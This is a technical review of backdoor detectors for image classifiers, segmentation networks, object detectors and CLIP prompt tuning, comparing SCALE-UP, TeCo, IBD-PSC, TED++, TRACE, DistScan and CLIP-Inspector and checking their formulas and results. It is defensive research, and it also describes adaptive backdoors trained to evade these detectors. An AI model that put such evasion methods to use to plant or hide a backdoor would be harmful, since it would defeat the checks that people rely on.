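Brightening a trigger does not weaken it, as Li and colleagues found. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP, the detector proposed by Guo and colleagues, brightens the whole image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it multiplies every pixel by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, lowers any value above 1 to 1 (clipping), and classifies the five results. The score, called scaled prediction consistency, is the share of the copies that keep the original label:

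SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / 5

Here C(x) is the class the network predicts. SCALE-UP flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the network labels a clean photograph "frog" and its five brightened copies "frog", "deer", "ship", "ship" and "ship". One of the five copies keeps the label, so the score is 0.2. Then suppose the same photograph carries a trigger for "truck", and the network labels this image and its first four brightened copies "truck" and the fifth copy "ship". Four of the five copies keep the label, so the score is 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 would pass the first image and flag the second.

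The basic version needs only the predicted labels and no clean images. But with five factors, the score can take only six values, which limits the defender's control over the false rejection rate. If 10% of clean images score 1, the defender can't get that rate below 10% without turning the detector off.

Multiplication also works with triggers that blending disrupts, such as warping. If an attacker warps an image and the defender then multiplies its pixel values by 3, the result is almost the same as warping a brighter image, so the warp stays intact everywhere.

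### The correction for each class

Clean images of some classes keep their labels under brightening more often than others. For defenders who have some clean images of each class (100 in the main experiments), Guo and colleagues offer a second version that adjusts the score using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the clean scores in the predicted class. They print it as

SPC(x) − μ/σ

This appears to lack brackets. The usual way to standardise a score is

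(SPC(x) − μ)/σ

Suppose clean images have μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1 in one class, and μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.3 in another. The printed formula subtracts μ/σ, which is 2 for both classes, so it doesn't adjust for the second class being more stable. With the brackets, the formula becomes (score − μ)/σ, and a score of 0.8 becomes 6 in the first class and 0.67 in the second, as the correction is meant to do. Guo and colleagues add that they "automatically balance" the two terms but don't explain how, so their code may compute something different from both versions.

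The correction made little difference in their tests. It raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet.

### How far the theorem reaches

Guo and colleagues support the method with a theorem about triggered images that fit the mask-and-pattern formula. It replaces the neural network with a kernel regression, which predicts by a weighted vote of the training images. A training image xᵢ votes on an input z with weight

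K(z, xᵢ) = exp(−2γ‖z − xᵢ‖²)

so nearby images count for more. If the training set has N_b clean images and N_p triggered ones, the theorem states that

C(n·x′) → target class as N_p → N_b, for every n ≥ 1

The proof compares each clean training image with its triggered copy. Outside the trigger, both are equally far from the brightened input n·x′. At a trigger pixel of value t, where the clean image has the value xᵢ, the clean image's squared distance exceeds the triggered copy's by

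δ² + 2(n − 1)·δ·t, where δ = t − xᵢ

The proof assumes that the second term averages to about zero. What remains is positive, so the triggered copies are nearer. They also make up half the training set and all have the target label, so the model predicts the target class.

Attackers normally poison far less than half of the training images. Guo and colleagues poisoned 5–10% in their experiments. At 10%, clean images outnumber triggered ones nine to one, so the argument works only if a triggered image has, on average, more than nine times the weight of a clean one. That may be true when the trigger is conspicuous, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

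The assumption about the second term can also fail. For a dim trigger pixel with t = 0.3 on a bright background with xᵢ = 0.8, δ is −0.5. With a multiplier of 11, the expression is 0.25 − 3 = −2.75, so the clean image is nearer.

The proof also does not account for clipping, and its formula for the trigger excludes warps. Most importantly for a detector, it does not cover clean images. A network that assigned every bright image to the target class would satisfy the theorem, but brightening would not reveal which of the images labelled as that class carried a trigger.

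### Results by kind of trigger

Guo and colleagues compared SCALE-UP with three other detectors that need only labels. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads the edges, DeepSweep applies a series of image transformations, and Frequency uses a separate network to look for traces of a trigger in the image's frequencies. The table gives AUROCs for the version of SCALE-UP that uses no clean images.

| Trigger | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | ShrinkPad, CIFAR-10 | DeepSweep, CIFAR-10 | Frequency, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, Tiny ImageNet |
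|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.967 | 0.891 | 0.936 |
| Patch on target-class images (Label-Consistent) | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.904 |
| Patch that tolerates changes (PhysicalBA) | 0.969 | 0.631 | 0.946 | 0.881 | 0.939 |
| Universal perturbation (TUAP) | 0.816 | 0.869 | 0.743 | 0.851 | 0.763 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.918 | 0.531 | 0.506 | 0.461 | 0.943 |
| Sample-specific noise (ISSBA) | 0.945 | 0.513 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.948 |
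| Source-specific patch | 0.971 | 0.949 | 0.967 | 0.891 | 0.936 |

SCALE-UP's advantage was largest on the warp and the sample-specific noise, where STRIP was also close to chance. SCALE-UP's AUROC stayed above 0.93 for larger patches on Tiny ImageNet and was at least 0.883 on CIFAR-10 when every class was a target. The check made classification only about 5% slower because the network processed the five copies as a batch.

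In the last row, SCALE-UP's AUROCs for the source-specific patch are oddly identical to those for the ordinary patch, to three decimals on both datasets, and the same is true of DeepSweep's. Two later papers contradict SCALE-UP's result on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC against a source-specific patch was 0.614 in *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) and 0.600 in *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Both papers used the attack by Tang and colleagues, which trains the network to ignore the patch on images from other classes. Guo and colleagues do not say whether their attack did this, and a backdoor less strictly confined to the source class would be easier to detect.

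The result for warps also fell, to 0.672 in tests by Hou and colleagues and 0.725 in tests by Le and colleagues. The results for patches held up in both sets of tests, and the result for sample-specific noise held up in its only retest. All these researchers were proposing competing detectors, but Yiming Li worked on both SCALE-UP and *IBD-PSC*, so at least one retest involved someone who knew SCALE-UP firsthand.

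Guo and colleagues warn that SCALE-UP may fail when the backdoor rarely succeeds. To test this, they lowered the share of poisoned training images to 0.4%, and the trigger then worked on fewer than 70% of images. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.8 across all triggered images and above 0.95 across those that fooled the network.

Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method, by training a CIFAR-10 network whose backdoor stops working when the image is brightened. The AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than chance. A little random noise stopped this backdoor from working but barely affected an ordinary one, so they suggest adding noise as a defence. They did not test an attacker who also trains the backdoor to withstand noise.

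### What clipping does to the image

Multiplying pixel values by 3 turns every pixel above a third of full brightness white. Multiplying by 11 does the same to every pixel above about 9% of full brightness. Hou and colleagues point out that this can cause both false positives and false negatives.

A clean image made up of pure black and white pixels, such as a black-and-white road sign, doesn't change, since 0 stays at 0 and 1 stays at 1. All five copies keep the label, so the image gets a score of 1. A white trigger square on a wall of brightness 0.4 disappears at the first step, because the wall turns white too. The network may then stop predicting the target class, which gives the triggered image a low score.

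Bright colour photographs are affected too. If every pixel value is above a third, all five copies are blank white. The score is then 1 if the network assigns a blank white picture to the class it predicted for the photograph, and 0 otherwise.

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows examples of these failures. Some clean images washed out completely and kept their label, and in others a dark object kept its shape while everything around it turned white. In one CIFAR-10 image, a blended trigger had nearly vanished at a factor of 7. With blended triggers, the scores of clean and triggered images were indistinguishable. Guo and colleagues' six main attacks did not include a blended picture.

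Hou and colleagues measured the false alarms on CIFAR-10, using the version of SCALE-UP with the class correction. Across eight attacks, it wrongly flagged 54% to 94% of clean images from the target class, compared with 19% to 29% of those from other classes. The gap could arise if backdoored networks tend to assign blank white pictures to the target class, though nobody has tested this. A defender who blocked every flagged image would block most clean images from the target class.

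Pal and colleagues use a modified score to clean training sets. They learn a mask that should keep only the effective part of the trigger, lower the pixel values slightly so that the trigger takes longer to turn white, and then multiply them. This makes the search for poisoned images more accurate, but it requires optimising over the whole training set, so it cannot replace a quick check on a single image.

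### Uneven resistance to corruption

TeCo, introduced by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, also needs only predicted labels and no clean images. It damages the suspect image with 15 common kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and proceeds as follows:

1. Classify the undamaged image.
2. For each corruption, increase the severity from 1 to 5 and record the first level at which the label changes. If it never changes, record 6.
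3. Calculate the standard deviation of the 15 recorded levels, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold.

With five corruptions, a clean image might give the levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.63. A triggered image might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.45, because the trigger survives three of the corruptions and fails at the first level of the other two.

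STRIP and SCALE-UP treat a stable prediction as suspicious, but TeCo looks for uneven stability. A trigger that survived every corruption at every severity would give 6 each time, so its standard deviation would be 0 and TeCo would pass it. TeCo therefore requires the trigger to survive some corruptions and fail under others, rather than to survive one particular disturbance. Consistent with this, when Hou and colleagues tested TeCo on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.998 for an ordinary patch but 0.748 for PhysicalBA, the patch that the attacker trains to tolerate changes. The gap was smaller on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, at 0.978 against 0.926.

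TeCo doesn't require the trigger to be small, to look the same in every image, or to work on every image. Liu and colleagues tested it on ten combinations of dataset and network, with up to seven attacks on each, including blended pictures, warps and sample-specific noise. The average AUROC for each combination was between 0.876 and 0.985. The lowest single result was 0.682, for a patch on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Hou and colleagues later measured an AUROC of 1.000 for a source-specific patch.

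Without clean images, a defender has difficulty choosing the threshold. Liu and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 1 for every network, which correctly classified about 79% of images as clean or triggered on average. On a convolutional network trained on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was only 65%, although the average AUROC there was 0.969. The scores separated clean from triggered images well, but the threshold was wrong, and the defender would have needed clean images to notice. TeCo can also require 75 extra classifications per image. Lowering the maximum severity reduces this number, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it usually reduced the AUROC only slightly.

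Liu and colleagues also trained backdoored CIFAR-10 networks to respond to corruption in the same way whether or not the trigger was present. For a patch trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.911 to between 0.576 and 0.675, but the attack's success rate dropped from 95% to between 30% and 74%. They conclude that attackers lose performance by evading TeCo. With sample-specific noise, that loss can be much smaller. In one setting, the AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while the trigger still worked on 91.7% of images and accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%. The same attack failed to evade TeCo on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, where the AUROC stayed above 0.91.

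### Amplifying the network instead of the image

Pixel values have an upper limit, but a network's parameters do not. IBD-PSC, the detector that Hou and colleagues proposed, therefore leaves the image alone and amplifies the network. It uses the batch normalisation layers, which standardise each feature and then rescale it:

b = γ·(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here a is the incoming feature, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets γ and β. IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in several of the last such layers, as follows:

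1. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, amplify one more layer at a time until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of labelled clean images (100 in the experiments).
2. Keep that network and make four more, each with one more amplified layer than the one before.
3. Give the suspect image to all five networks and average the probabilities they assign to the class that the original network predicted.
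4. Flag the image if the average is above 0.9.

If the five networks assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a clean image's original class, the average is 0.36 and the image passes. If they all assign a probability of at least 0.95 to the target class for a triggered image, IBD-PSC flags it.

Hou and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. They assume that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and argue that a backdoor makes the target class's distribution the widest, because it must also cover triggered images of every kind. Far from the centre, the widest distribution has the highest density. Amplifying a layer pushes all features outwards, so with enough amplification the network should assign every image to the target class. As amplification increases, the predicted label changes for clean images from other classes but stays the same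 for triggered images, which the network already assigns to the target class.

The theorem covers the amplification of any single layer, but their own measurements contradict it. When they multiplied the first layer's parameters by 100,000 in a network with the adaptive patch of Qi and colleagues, only 0.44% of clean images moved to the target class, compared with all clean images in the other three networks they tested. The theorem also implies that clean images of the target class should keep their label and raise false alarms. When the trigger was a warp, IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 69.2% of these images, compared with 8.2% of clean images from other classes. When the trigger was an ordinary patch, it flagged only 0.2% of the target-class images, so the theorem is at best a partial explanation.

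In the main tests on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC's AUROC was at least 0.972 for all seven triggers, including 0.998 for a blended picture and 0.984 for a warp. Hou and colleagues report an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP in the same table, but its seven results average 0.874. IBD-PSC's average is still higher, at about 0.99, but the gap is less than half of what the reported averages show.

To simulate an attacker who knows the method, they trained networks that, when amplified, still classify clean images correctly. The AUROC stayed at or above 0.979 for patch and rotation triggers but fell as low as 0.819 for a warp trigger. They attribute this resistance to the method's first step, which tends to select different layers from those the attacker trained against.

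The test leaves the image intact, so the trigger can be large, vary between images or stop working when its pixels change. However, it must still produce features that keep the target class's score highest as the defender amplifies the later layers. The defender needs access to the network's weights, and the network must have batch normalisation layers, which many vision transformers lack.

Source-specific triggers remain a weak point. Hou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.986 for the attack by Tang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, but Le and colleagues measured 0.834 on the same dataset and 0.488 on GTSRB. Wei Luo and Leo Yu Zhang worked on both papers, so careless reproduction is unlikely to explain the difference. The networks and training settings may have differed.

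### Following an image through the layers

TED and its successor TED++ (October 2025) leave the image and the network unchanged. At every layer, they compare the suspect image's activations with those of labelled clean images to check whether the image stays close to its predicted class. An image of a frog with a trigger for "truck" should be close to other frog images in the early layers and to truck images only in later layers.

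At each layer, TED sorts the clean images by how close their activations are to the suspect image's. It records the rank of the first one that belongs to the predicted class. Suppose the defender has five clean images from each of ten classes. For a genuine truck, the ranks at four layers might be 3, 1, 1 and 1. For the triggered frog, they might be 21, 12, 1 and 1.

Le and colleagues found that TED often misses triggered images because a rank doesn't measure how far away the nearest neighbour is. With thousands of activations per layer, a triggered image can be far from every clean image and still have a truck as its nearest neighbour. TED++ therefore sets a maximum distance for each layer, estimated from how far apart neighbouring clean images are. If the nearest clean truck is beyond that distance, TED++ replaces the rank with the worst possible one. In the example, if the nearest truck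 at the third layer were too far away, the frog's ranks would change from 21, 12, 1 and 1 to 21, 12, 50 and 1.

Both methods decide whether to flag an image using principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the rank sequences of clean images vary. TED++ reconstructs the suspect image's sequence using only those patterns and flags the image if the error is too large.

The table gives AUROCs from the experiments by Le and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with five clean images per class for TED and TED++.

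| Trigger | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.964 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Blended picture | 0.688 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| Adaptive patch | 0.796 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.996 |
| Adaptively blended picture | 0.755 | 0.859 | 0.623 | 0.931 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.725 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.917 |
| Pattern that differs from image to image (IAD) | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.999 |
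| Source-specific patch (TaCT) | 0.600 | 0.834 | 0.686 | 1.000 |
| Source-specific, with a different pattern on each image (SSDT) | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.925 | 0.998 |

TED++ did best on the two source-specific triggers, and IBD-PSC did better on the ordinary patch, the blended picture and the warp. All the TED++ AUROCs in the table are rounded from multiples of 0.0004, the pattern that 50 clean and 50 triggered images would produce. With so few images, AUROC differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance.

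With only two clean images per class, TED++ averaged an AUROC of 0.946 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.692 for TED. On Tiny ImageNet, with five images per class, TED++ averaged 0.892 over four triggers. On SSDT in the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.792, compared with 0.335 for IBD-PSC.

TED++ requires the activations of triggered images to differ from those of the target class in at least some layers. It does not require the trigger to survive any disturbance, to be small, to look the same on every image or to work on every class. The defender must be able to read the activations at every layer and have at least two labelled clean images per class. If the defender has no images for some classes, TED++ can substitute the most probable class for which it has images, but with 40% of the classes missing, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.880.

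Le and colleagues argue that nobody has yet built a backdoor whose activations are perfectly inseparable from those of the target class. Their evidence is that TED++ detects the adaptive triggers of Qi and colleagues, which were meant to prevent such separation. But those triggers predate TED++, and Le and colleagues did not test a network trained to keep triggered images within the distance limits at every layer.

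## The same tests in segmentation, object detection and vision-language models

The tests described so far assume a network that gives each image one label. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A trigger can change part of either output and leave the rest unchanged. Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with text, so an attacker can also plant the backdoor on the text side.

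### One entropy value per pixel

*Poisoning the Pixels* adapts STRIP to street-scene segmentation by computing the entropy of each pixel's class probabilities instead of one entropy per blend. The test combines these entropies into a single score. The threshold is a low percentile of the scores for clean images.

The evaluation covered nine attacks, with 250 clean and 250 triggered images. STRIP's scores for the two groups largely overlapped. It detected between 1.7% and 10.7% of triggered images, and its reported AUROCs ranged from 0.426 to 0.517.

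A trigger that alters only some pixels has little effect on an image-wide score. Suppose the score is the average over all pixels, with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ for clean images. If a trigger fixes the prediction for a share a of the pixels and their entropy falls to 0, the score becomes

H = (1 − a)·μ

At a false rejection rate of 1%, the boundary is μ − 2.33σ, so detection requires

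a ≥ 2.33σ/μ

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the trigger must control at least 23% of the image. A car that covers 5% of the image would lower the score only to 0.95, a value many clean images also have. In a classifier, the same trigger would control the whole output.

This dilution may not be the full explanation. One of the nine attacks relabelled background areas, such as pavement as road. These areas often fill much of a street scene, but STRIP's AUROC was still only 0.488. Beatrix, a detector that checks for unusual correlations among a network's internal features, had its best result on this attack (0.655), and *Poisoning the Pixels* attributes this to the large area affected. STRIP may have failed because blending destroyed the trigger, or because the network stayed confident about road and sky pixels even in blends of clean street scenes, most of which have road at the bottom and sky at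 the top.

The published AUROCs for TeCo, the detector that corrupts the image in 15 ways, are also not true AUROCs, because they change with the threshold. They equal the average of the share of triggered images caught and the share of clean images passed at that threshold. STRIP's figures fit the same formula. If they were calculated that way, STRIP flagged between 5% and 25% of clean images, and for seven of the nine attacks it flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. The accuracy figures also show that some test sets can't have been half clean and half triggered. The overlapping score distributions are therefore better evidence of failure than the AUROCs.

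*ConSeg* (2025), which presents another segmentation attack, similarly reports that STRIP classified more than 99.8% of triggered images as clean. By comparison, a detector that flagged 1% of images at random would classify 99% as clean.

Within the area it controls, a segmentation trigger may well work on any image and survive blending, but neither property measurably affects a score computed over the whole image.

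### Boxes that appear and vanish

With an object detector, a defender can avoid the dilution by testing each box separately. *BadDet* (2022) does this with Detector Cleanse, which overlays pieces of clean objects on a small region of each predicted box and measures the entropy of the box's class probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* that this method assumes the defender knows the details of the attack.

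The detector TRACE blends the image with different backgrounds and measures how much the model's confidence in each object varies. Confidence in an ordinary object depends partly on its surroundings. For example, a network may mistake a bird for a fish if the background is under water. When a trigger creates a false object, confidence in that object doesn't depend on the surroundings in this way, so it varies less. In a demonstration with 50 backgrounds at 15% opacity, the variance for a trigger that produced a false "person" was 0.008, clearly lower than for ordinary objects. TRACE uses the lowest variance of any object as the image's score, so one suspicious object in a crowded scene is enough to flag the image.

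Some harmless objects are just as stable. A stop sign has such a uniform shape and colour that the network recognises it against almost any background. TRACE therefore compares stable objects with reference pictures of their predicted class and ignores those that match closely.

A trigger that makes an object vanish leaves no box whose confidence can be measured. For this case, TRACE adds foreground objects to the image. Detections then vary more in triggered images than in clean ones, the opposite of what happens when the background is varied. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC 30% higher than earlier detectors in experiments with seven attacks.

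For false objects, TRACE relies on the same two properties as STRIP: the trigger works in any scene and survives a light blend. For vanishing objects, it relies on the trigger's effect on its surroundings, which isn't one of the five properties.

### Counting raw predictions

Model-level detection requires a harder search in object detection. ODSCAN reconstructs triggers by searching for a local, solid-coloured patch that turns one class of object into another. Other triggers affect the whole scene. They can make objects of every class vanish, so there is no particular source class, or fill the picture with arbitrary false objects, so there is no particular target class. If the trigger's size, shape and style are also unknown, there are too many possibilities to search.

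Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, avoid the search altogether. An object detector first produces a large number of candidate boxes, many of which cover the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. In a clean network, the classes of the candidates occur in roughly the same proportions as the objects in the training data. Backdoor training shifts these proportions, even on images without a trigger. The method, DistScan, measures the shift:

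1. Run the network on clean images and collect the candidates before NMS.
2. Discard those with a confidence below 0.0005 and count the rest by class.
3. Convert the counts to shares B, and the class counts of the training data to shares R.
4. Flag the network if the Jensen-Shannon divergence between B and R exceeds a threshold.

With M as the average of the two distributions, the divergence is

JS(B, R) = ½·KL(B‖M) + ½·KL(R‖M)

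where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M) measures how far P is from M. Suppose the training data contain two classes in equal numbers. If the candidates split 52–48, the divergence is about 0.0003 bits. If they split 70–30, it is about 0.03, a hundred times as much.

The main test used 288 networks, of which 72 were clean. Each network was either YOLOv5, which predicts boxes and classes in one pass, or Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Each was trained on either PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes, or COCO, which has 80. The table gives the share of networks that DistScan correctly classified as clean or backdoored, with equal numbers of each in every comparison.

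| Effect of the trigger | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False objects across the scene | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| All objects vanish | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 94.4% |
| All objects get the same wrong class | 100% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% |

The average is 96.99%. ODSCAN classified every network as clean, so it scored 50% throughout. The paper's headline lead of 27.32 percentage points is over a third method, MIA. MIA works only on two-stage detectors, so the lead applies only to Faster R-CNN.

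These accuracies are best cases, because Longtian Wang and colleagues chose the threshold for each method that gave the highest accuracy on the networks they were testing. They also seem to have chosen it separately for each attack, since the same 18 clean YOLOv5 networks on COCO produced one false alarm in the second row and none in the others. A defender couldn't do this without knowing which attack to expect. The AUROCs, which don't depend on a chosen threshold, were between 0.91 and 1.00. In a further test on 360 networks with other attacks and designs, the average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN.

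On Faster R-CNN, the result depends heavily on the settings. Raising the confidence cutoff from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut the average accuracy on COCO from 95.4% to 67.6%. YOLOv5 was much less sensitive to the cutoff. On Faster R-CNN, the method also needs cropped pictures of single objects. With random whole images, accuracy was 67.6% on VOC and 68.5% on COCO.

DistScan needs the network's raw predictions and the class counts of its training data, but not its weights. If the network's supplier also provides the counts, the defender has to trust the party under suspicion. A clean network whose training deliberately favoured rare classes could also show a shift.

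DistScan does not depend on any of the five trigger properties. It never activates the backdoor, so the trigger can be large, fragile or different in every image. Instead, it relies on how the backdoor changes the frequency of classes among the candidates. Attacks with a target class made that class more frequent, while an attack that hid one class made it rarer.

ODSCAN assumes that the trigger is a local patch that turns one class into another. The scene-wide attacks did not fit that assumption, so ODSCAN's failure doesn't rule out trigger reconstruction for object detectors in general.

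### A bounded perturbation for CLIP

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and CLIP assigns an image to the class whose description has the most similar representation. In the form of prompt tuning considered here, a company adapts CLIP to its own classes by leaving both encoders unchanged and training only a small extra network, which reads the image and adjusts the class descriptions. A backdoor in this network barely changes the representation of a triggered image, but it changes the text representations so that the target class matches the image best. Detectors that inspect the encoders therefore don't find the backdoor.

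Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, look for such a backdoor from the outside. For each class c, they search for one perturbation δ that makes the model assign unrelated images to c. They use about 1,000 unlabelled images that show none of the candidate classes. If l_c(x) is the similarity between image x and class c, the search minimises

L(δ) = −(1/|D|) Σₓ [l_c(x + δ) − max_{k≠c} l_k(x + δ)]

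subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

D is the set of images, and the bracketed term is the margin by which class c's similarity exceeds the highest similarity of any other class. If those similarities are 0.30 and 0.27, the margin is 0.03. Raising both by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged, so the search has to find a change that favours c in particular. The bound limits each pixel change to 4 on the 0–255 scale. The search takes only 32 steps per class.

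In a comparison on four datasets, perturbations from this objective moved 91.1% of images into the target class. Minimising cross-entropy, as Neural Cleanse does, gave 81.5%, and maximising l_c alone gave 77.7%.

Each class then gets a score based on its success rate on new images and its average loss during the search:

S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c)

A z-score is a class's distance from the average of all classes, in standard deviations. A target class should have high success and low loss. CLIP-Inspector standardises S(c) again across the classes and flags the model if the largest value is at least 2.

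Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 correctly. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, which minimises the number of changed pixels. The table shows how often each method flagged the correct target class.

| Trigger | CLIP-Inspector | Neural Cleanse | Pixel Backdoor |
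|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole image (BadCLIP) | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Visible noise over the whole image (Blended) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Faint changes to about 3% of pixels (SIBA) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Wrong classes flagged in these 40 models | 2 | 121 | 45 |

Neural Cleanse penalises the area of the mask but not the strength of the change, so it tends to return a pattern of a few pixels with extreme values. It can find such a pattern for nearly every class, whether or not there is a backdoor. CLIP-Inspector instead limits the strength of the change but not its area.

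The three wrong verdicts were a false alarm on aircraft models, a missed warp trigger on textures and a missed BadCLIP trigger on satellite images. Jindal and colleagues attribute them to classes that are hard to tell apart, and argue that a model with such poor accuracy would not be worth backdooring. But the clean satellite model classified 91% of images correctly in the classes it was tuned on. The satellite miss may be better explained by the dataset having only ten classes. One class among ten can have a z-score of at most 3, compared with 7 among 50, so a target class has less room to exceed the cutoff of 2. The verdict on another satellite model counts as correct, although CLIP-Inspector missed the target class and flagged the model because of a different one.

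CLIP-Inspector's decision rule is unclear. Some published anomaly scores exceed 13, which is impossible for the final z-score with 50 classes but possible for S(c). If the scores of 50 clean classes followed a normal distribution, at least one would exceed 2 about 68% of the time, yet CLIP-Inspector flagged only one of the ten clean models. A defender should therefore use models known to be clean to set the cutoff, and ten are too few to establish a false alarm rate.

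Jindal and colleagues also trained backdoors that respond only to the exact trigger and ignore slightly altered versions. The attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 64%. They report that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten backdoors, after excluding one detection because the reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than half of the images. The same rule should also exclude a second detection, which leaves seven.

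The reconstructed triggers seem to use the planted shortcut. Brief retraining on correctly labelled images that carried the reconstructed triggers reduced the average success rate of the attackers' triggers from 84.4% to 6.1%. Retraining with random noise instead left the rate at 52.7%.

CLIP-Inspector relies mainly on the trigger working on any image, including images from outside the task. None of the four attacks used a source-specific trigger, which would lack this property. CLIP-Inspector also still looks for a small change, but it limits how much each pixel changes rather than how many pixels change. The attacker's own trigger need not be faint. The visible noise trigger changed pixels by at least 40 on the 0–255 scale, ten times the limit, and CLIP-Inspector still found a faint substitute in all ten models.
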